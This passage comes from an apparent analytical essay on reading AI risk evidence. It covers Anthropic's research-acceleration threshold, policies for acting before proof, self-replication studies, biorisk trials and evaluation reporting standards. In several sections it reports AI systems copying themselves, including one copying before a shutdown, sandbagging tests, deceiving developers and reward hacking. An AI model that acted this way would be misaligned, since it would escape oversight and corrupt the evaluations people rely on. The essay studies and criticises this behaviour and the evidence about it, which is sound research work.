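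METR also spent 11 weeks investigating the acceleration and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, so readers can't easily check the conclusion.

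Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted material.) Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and it changed its account of the matter in successive versions of the required filing:

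| Date of filing | What Anthropic told investors |
| --- | --- |
| 26 October 2026 | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred |
| 2 November 2026 | This had already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November 2026 | It had met the threshold |

The middle version is Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In the last version, Anthropic explained that its determination was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had released Claude Mythos 5.2, which it thought did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the determination concerns the company's progress as a whole, while the assessment concerns a single model. The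 other way to meet the threshold is for a model to be able to substitute for all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers, and Anthropic thought Mythos 5.2 was not close to this.

Anthropic relied on expectations partly because, as it said in the filing, much of the evidence comes from "lagging indicators". Suppose research speed doubles in January, the first models to benefit appear in May, and evaluators need two more releases, three months apart, before they trust the trend. They would detect the change in November. By then the company would have made as much progress in 10 months as it would have made in 20 at the old pace.

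The disadvantage is that expectations are even harder for outsiders to check than observations. The material Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment included its forecasts for future models. The filing does not specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. A company could also rely on private forecasts to decide that it hasn't met a threshold.

Anthropic also applied a different burden of proof from the one it had used for Opus 4. In biology, it had acted because it had not shown that the model was well below the threshold. Under the same rule for research, it would have had to act by August, when it privately thought it plausible that the factor exceeded two. Instead, it treated the research threshold as unmet until it determined otherwise in November.

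Anthropic's response also differed, because in biology it had safeguards to switch on. At the research threshold, it plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems, and publish reports for outside review. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them on its own. In the filing, it said it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

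### Three policies for the time before proof

A developer that can no longer rule out a danger can apply safeguards at once, look for a harder test, or wait until someone proves that the danger exists.

The best reason to apply safeguards at once is that it puts the burden of proof on the developer, who knows most about the model and controls the testing. Ho and Berg found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had tested their models for biological risks at all. If safeguards depend on proof of danger, a company that runs no tests never has to add any. If they depend on a failure to rule danger out, the same company has to add them immediately. (It might still run a feeble test and announce that the model had failed it, so somebody independent has to check the elicitation.)

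If the model turns out to be harmless, the company has spent money on safeguards and blocked legitimate work unnecessarily. The mistake can also become permanent, because once models have saturated every test, nobody can rule out danger, and every new model needs the safeguards regardless of what it can do. That may be acceptable when the safeguard is a narrow classifier, but it would be much harder to accept if the required response were to stop training.

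A harder test can avoid that drawback by showing which models need the safeguards. Ho and Berg thought one might be needed to reduce the uncertainty about Opus 4, and METR's longer tasks revealed differences that its old ones no longer could. But Righetti's sceptics can always ask for another test. If the developer releases the model before the result arrives, users are exposed to whatever risk the test is meant to measure. The developer may also have a newer model by then that the test doesn't cover.

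Waiting for proof makes most sense when the response would be very disruptive and the precursor is common. Nearly all leading models can now do sophisticated engineering, so a rule that halted research whenever a model had this ability would have halted it long ago, including work on harmless models. People whose work would be disrupted can reasonably ask for better evidence. But if they are wrong, the proof may come only when the harm happens. In AI research, proof may also come too late to be useful, since Anthropic admits that it has failed to notice an acceleration until after it had happened.

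Numbers make the choice between these policies clearer. Suppose there is an 8% chance that a model is dangerous, in which case a year of use without safeguards would cause $2 billion of harm, spread evenly over the year. Safeguards would prevent all of it but cost $40 million a year, including the legitimate work they block. A test that always gives the right answer takes three months and costs $2 million. No other proof arrives during the year. (All these figures are invented.)

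| Policy | Expected cost over the year |
| --- | --- |
| Wait for proof | $160 million |
| Release the model without safeguards, test it, then act on the result | $44 million |
| Keep safeguards on all year without testing | $40 million |
| Keep safeguards on during the test, then act on the result | $14 million |

The cheapest policy here is to use the safeguards while looking for a better test, and to remove them if the model passes as safe. This is roughly what Anthropic said it would do with Opus 4. If the chance of danger is below 2%, it costs less to leave the safeguards off during the test, and below about 0.14% it costs least to wait for proof. But the policy depends on having a test that works. If the harder test is also inconclusive, the developer has to keep the safeguards on all year and has spent $2 million for nothing.

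In biology, a developer can put classifiers on a model and keep selling it while testing continues, but in automated research the risky activity is the company's own work. The company could record that work and monitor the agents doing it, which might catch sabotage or a rogue deployment, and it could drop both measures if the alarm proved false. But neither measure would slow the research. If the danger is that capabilities are improving faster than anyone can prepare for them, the company would have to slow down before it knew whether it needed to.

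## How confusing the two produces false reassurance and false alarm

People can choose a warning sign well, test for it properly and still draw the wrong conclusion from the result. (Israel's analysts in 1973 made a different mistake, since they reasoned validly from a false premise.) Four confusions recur in arguments about AI:

| What people know | What they wrongly conclude | What they should ask |
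| --- | --- | --- |
| A model has an ability that the harm requires | The danger has arrived | What else does the harm require? |
| Nobody has observed any harm | Models can't cause it | Would anyone have observed it by now? |
| A model supplies one of several things that are sufficient together | The model is sufficient | Who already has the others? |
| A developer has added safeguards | The model is dangerous | Did the developer have proof, or was it being careful? |

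### A precursor mistaken for the danger

In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They told two AI systems to replicate themselves and then did not intervene. The system built on Meta's Llama 3.1 produced a separate working copy in five of ten trials, and the one built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 did so in nine. Both models were weaker than the leading models from OpenAI and Google, and those companies had reported the lowest level of risk for self-replication.

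Pan and colleagues call self-replication "the essential step for AI to outsmart the human beings", which describes a necessary precursor. But they also cite the Asilomar AI Principles, a 2017 statement by scientists and industry leaders, as warning that the ability to self-replicate and self-improve is "sufficient" for AI to outsmart humanity one day. Their experiment didn't test self-improvement, so it didn't show that this sufficient condition had been met.

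The experiment showed that a model doesn't have to be among the most capable to make its own plans, deal with unexpected obstacles and sometimes take more than 30 steps without human help. But the researchers had told the systems to replicate, and had provided both the files and somewhere to run the copy, so the experiment tested very little of the five-step escape described earlier. In a further demonstration, a system copied itself before a shutdown, but only because a person had arranged for it to receive an instruction to do so.

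The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench separately tests the components of self-replication: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it and keeping the copy running. On 11 of these tasks, the institute found that the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The tasks are simplified versions of real-world ones. Models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto the computers and keep their access. The institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the tested skills as precursor capabilities. The institute cautions that even a model with a perfect score might not be able to replicate itself, and might not try.

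When the Fudan team later tested more systems, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that 11 of 32 could replicate, including some with models small enough to run on a personal computer. They still called self-replication a red line, but they also wrote that their findings gave the world a "crucial time buffer" in which to agree on rules. "Time buffer" describes a precursor better than "red line" does, because there would be no buffer if the danger had already arrived.

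*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) concluded that this follow-up and RepliBench pointed in opposite directions, and rated the evidence on self-replication as "speculative". But the results may be compatible. A model might be able to start a copy on a computer that researchers provide and still be unable to keep one running on a computer it has to obtain for itself.

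*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) separates the early warning from the danger. It places AI agents in a "yellow zone" for self-replication, which calls for precautions before release. It reserves the red line for an agent that replicates without permission and causes widespread, critical disruption. Nobody could mistake a laboratory test for that disruption, but the red line can't give any warning, because the harm has already happened by the time an agent crosses it. People therefore have to rely on the yellow zone for warning.

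A similar dispute began in October 2026, when Anthropic published research on small models that anyone can download. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that these models could do many of the steps needed to spread between devices but could not complete the whole process. One larger open model did complete it in a simulated network, and Anthropic estimated that a small model could match it by the end of the year. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiment was "engineered to succeed, and even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline".

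Kurtzer is right that success under favourable conditions is weak evidence of danger in the real world. But failure under those conditions is fairly strong evidence that the small models couldn't yet do the task, as Anthropic also reported. The remaining disagreement is about a forecast, which the experiment alone can't settle.

### The absence of harm mistaken for the absence of danger

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence that AI helps people develop biological weapons. It covers chatbots, which might help an attacker find information and plan, and specialised biological tools, which might help design a dangerous organism. In a RAND study with 45 participants and an OpenAI study with 100, people with a chatbot and the internet did not do significantly better than people with only the internet. The paper also reports "no known examples"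 of anyone misusing biological AI tools to cause real-world harm, and concludes that the AI of the time posed no immediate biological risk.

Peppin and colleagues don't treat their finding about chatbots as proof that AI is safe. They write that it "does not offer conclusions for future models" and that dismissing the risk "would be irresponsible". They also have better grounds for reassurance than the lack of an attack. An attacker needs materials, equipment and laboratory skills, and if AI doesn't supply these, most people still can't carry out an attack.

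One of their inferences goes too far. They infer from studies that found no significant improvement that chatbots do "not meaningfully increase the risk" that someone could plan and conduct an attack. But they acknowledge that the studies were small, and a small study can easily miss a meaningful improvement.

The lack of an attack is even weaker evidence. Parry and colleagues' forecasters thought that if AI gave novices substantial help in the laboratory, the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A year without an outbreak would be 99.3% likely if AI gave this help and roughly 99.7% likely if it didn't, a likelihood ratio of about 0.996. At that rate, it would take more than 170 years without an outbreak to halve the odds that AI was giving novices this much help.

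The absence of harm is stronger evidence of safety when the harm would be frequent and easy to see. If AI made credit-card fraud ten times easier, banks would probably notice within months.

Some dangers are hard to observe. UK AISI has not yet detected a model sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on its tests, without being instructed to. But it found that models can sandbag when told to, and that its detection methods were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task. A model that sandbagged skilfully might leave the same record as one that never did. UK AISI has not taken the lack of uninstructed cases as a reason to stop looking for them.

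Researchers may also refuse to run the test that would reveal the danger. No responsible researcher would release an AI onto the internet to find out whether it could survive there. Uuk and colleagues point out that realistic evidence about the most dangerous abilities may therefore be impossible to get. If so, the lack of a realistic demonstration is almost no evidence that a model lacks the ability, because we would expect no demonstration either way.

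"No strong evidence" can mean that researchers looked carefully and found nothing, or that nobody has looked carefully. Ho and Berg thought published tests provided no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but largely because the tests revealed so little. Hong and colleagues give a similar warning about the null result of their laboratory trial. *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* calls for better experiments to find out whether future models will increase the risk, but a company could quote its title as reassurance.

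### One requirement mistaken for the full set

Peppin and colleagues describe an early study by Soice and colleagues in which three small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to explore how to plan a biological attack. Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make pathogens capable of causing a pandemic accessible to many people, including some with almost no laboratory experience.

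The study had no comparison group, so it couldn't show that chatbots were more useful than a search engine. Even if they were, the students had obtained only information and had not acquired materials or made anything in a laboratory. Information might be the last thing an attacker needs, but only if they already have everything else.

Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. This is reassuring about everyone else, as long as AI doesn't teach them the skills, but less so about the 30,000, since some of them might lack only the information or planning help that a chatbot can provide.

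People can make the same mistake about loss of control. Uuk and colleagues assessed eight properties of AI systems that they regard as necessary for it, including strategic deception, persuasion and self-replication. They declined to combine the eight ratings into an estimate for loss of control because nobody knows whether all eight would be sufficient. A regulator who learned that a model had all of them would have good reason to worry, but not proof that loss of control would follow.

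Yet Uuk and colleagues' headline finding is that loss of control is "weakly plausible", the same rating they gave the best-supported properties. If all eight properties are necessary, the one with the least support should matter most. That property is situational awareness, and they thought the evidence leaned slightly against models from before mid-2025 having it. They don't contradict themselves, because they explain that their ratings describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of harm. But a reader who takes "weakly plausible" as a rating of the danger has combined the properties in a way that Uuk and colleagues declined to.

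The eight are probably not all necessary, either. A model might cause harm through reward hacking, in which it exploits its developers' mistake of rewarding the wrong behaviour, or through goal misgeneralisation, in which it learns the wrong goal even though they rewarded the right behaviour. Either could lead to a loss of control without the other, so a model that showed no sign of one might still be dangerous.

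### A precaution mistaken for proof

Developers of leading models have largely agreed on one threshold for biological risk, which concerns models that significantly help people with little scientific training create biological threats. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, describes this agreement and calls the threshold "critical". The Forum notes that information alone may not get an attacker past practical obstacles such as finding a laboratory, so a model that crosses the threshold may not be dangerous, even though the word "critical" suggests it is. The Forum therefore wants developers to use the threshold mainly to decide whether to assess a model further or add safeguards.

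A company's precautions can be mistaken for an admission that its model is dangerous. *How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts that Peppin and colleagues found no immediate risk in December 2024, but that by April 2025 OpenAI had "reversed its own assessment", and a month later Anthropic's test results for Claude Opus 4 were enough to trigger stricter safeguards. OpenAI had said only that its models were approaching its High threshold, and Anthropic acted because it couldn't rule the danger out. The paper's account makes it look as if the two companies had proved the reviewers wrong, but the companies could lack proof that their models were safe even if the reviewers had found no proof of danger.

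The confusion gives companies a reason to delay safeguards. If journalists, investors and regulators treat every precaution as an admission that a model is dangerous, a company that adds safeguards early will suffer for it, while a competitor that does nothing will look safer. Companies can reduce this risk by explaining the reason for each precaution when they announce it. "We could not rule this out" and "we have shown that the model can do this" call for different reactions, even if the safeguards are the same.

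### What the mistakes cost

False reassurance can leave people exposed to a catastrophe that safeguards would have prevented. False alarms use up money and attention and block useful work. Uuk and colleagues worry that regulators might divert resources from risks with stronger evidence to loss of control, though they oppose dismissing loss of control. Peppin and colleagues think research and policy on biological risk should concentrate on AI trained for biology rather than on every general-purpose model.

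Repeated false alarms also damage evaluators' credibility, but how much depends on what they claimed. In the earlier worked example, 7.9% of the models with a precursor were dangerous. If evaluators issue warnings about ten such models, chosen independently, there is a 44% chance that all ten are harmless. The public would then have good reason to ignore an eleventh warning if the evaluators had announced each time that the danger had arrived. But if they had said each time that the risk had risen from 5% to about 8%, ten harmless models would not be very surprising, and the eleventh warning would deserve as much attention as the first.

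When a model crosses a threshold and nothing happens, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the explanation is a correction or an excuse. In December 2024, Pan and colleagues described AI systems that copied themselves in a laboratory as having crossed a red line. By July 2025, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* put similar behaviour in a yellow zone. This looks like a correction, because replication in a laboratory did not show that widespread disruption was under way. But a company that wanted to release a dangerous model could also move its red line and call it a correction. Such a change is easier to trust if the people making it have nothing to gain, or if they make it before they know which models it will affect.

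A company can also fail to notice that it has crossed a threshold because the baseline it uses for comparison keeps moving. Suppose each new model raises novices' success rate by a fifth over what they could achieve with existing tools, including the previous model. No single model comes close to doubling the rate, but after five models it is about two and a half times what it was. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a moving baseline can hide dangerous increases like this. At the time of that warning, OpenAI used a fixed baseline of the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic used the online resources of 2023. The Forum adds that a fixed baseline may become too inflexible as the wider risks change.

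### Commitments that nobody made

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents if-then commitments as a way to prepare for dangerous abilities without slowing AI unnecessarily. Some people who think developers have let too many warning signs pass also want "retroactive" commitments, under which developers would act as if they had made sensible promises several years ago and now had to keep them.

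Someone in 2020 might have promised to pause AI development if a model appeared to deceive its developers or pretended to share their goals. Uuk and colleagues report several independent demonstrations of such behaviour, but they rate the evidence as weak, partly because the experiments were artificial. Supporters of retroactive commitments reply that models needn't have met the imagined condition exactly. They argue that developers should pause when AI looks potentially dangerous, rather than wait until it is definitely dangerous, and resume only after safety researchers have agreed on precautions and developers have put them in place.

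Under this argument, deceptive behaviour is a precursor that triggers a response, not proof. This also guards against the risk that people, who get used to each new ability soon after it appears, will accept a series of developments they would have rejected if they had considered them together.

But nobody made these commitments, so someone has to invent them now, already knowing which signs have appeared. Someone in 2020 could just as easily have promised to pause when an AI could write working programs. Models can now do that, and most of them are harmless. Choosing imagined promises that would require a pause today is the reverse of moving a threshold after a model has crossed it, and it is just as hard for outsiders to trust.

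People have also learned more about the signs since 2020. If deceptive behaviour turns out to be common in artificial tests of models that can't do much harm, it is weaker evidence of danger than it once seemed, and policy should change accordingly. An early pause might also use up political support that would be more valuable later, when models are closer to being dangerous and researchers know better how to use the time.

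This is a good reply to the demand for an automatic pause, but if developers would once have considered deceptive behaviour a reason to stop, and no longer do, they should still be able to say what they have learned about it. It isn't enough to answer that models have behaved this way for years without causing a disaster.

### Deciding in advance what a score means

Developers can avoid both kinds of hindsight by writing down, before running a test, how they will interpret the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard with 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. One criterion is whether a result could be strong evidence that a model has a worrying ability or lacks it. To get full credit, a developer has to give the scores that would count as evidence either way, justify them, and state whether it chose them before or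 after the test.

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting:

| Score | Interpretation |
| --- | --- |
| Below 60% | Strong evidence that the model lacks the worrying ability |
| 60% or above | Some evidence that the model has it, and a reason for further testing |

In the example, novices with an undergraduate-level scientific background score 60%. The test is probably much easier than helping someone in a real laboratory, so a model that does worse than the novices clearly lacks expert-level ability. A model that does better might have that ability, or might just be good at multiple-choice questions. The developer also admits that about 30% of the questions cover techniques that most attackers wouldn't need.

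For example, suppose that 97% of models with the ability score at least 60%, and half of the models without it do too. If evaluators initially put the chance that a model has the ability at 30%, a score below 60% lowers it to about 2.5%, while a score of 60% or more raises it only to about 45%.

With this table in the report, readers can see from the start that no score on this test would prove that the model has the ability, so a critic can't present a score of 75% as proof of danger. The developer can't present that score as a pass either, and a developer whose model scores 62% can't decide afterwards that the cut-off should have been 65%. A table like this might also have exposed the problem Ho and Berg found in Anthropic's trial, where the score that would indicate significant additional risk came to 125%.

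Many developers' reports fall far short of this standard. McCaslin and colleagues write that the reports often omit basic details of the methods, and that some developers modify published tests without clearly explaining the changes. Four of the companies that Ho and Berg examined had published no biological tests to score. McCaslin and colleagues tried their criteria on several existing reports to check that different reviewers would understand them in the same way, giving one point for each criterion met and half a point for partial compliance.

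Even a perfect score on the standard would not show that a model was safe, because the standard covers only the reporting, and a developer could earn full marks for an honest account of a bad test. The standard also doesn't require the developer to act when a model scores above 60%, so a developer could write "further testing needed" about every new model and never do the testing. To prevent this, the developer's safety policy would have to attach a response to each row of the table, such as requiring safeguards for any model that scores 60% or more until a harder test has ruled out the danger.
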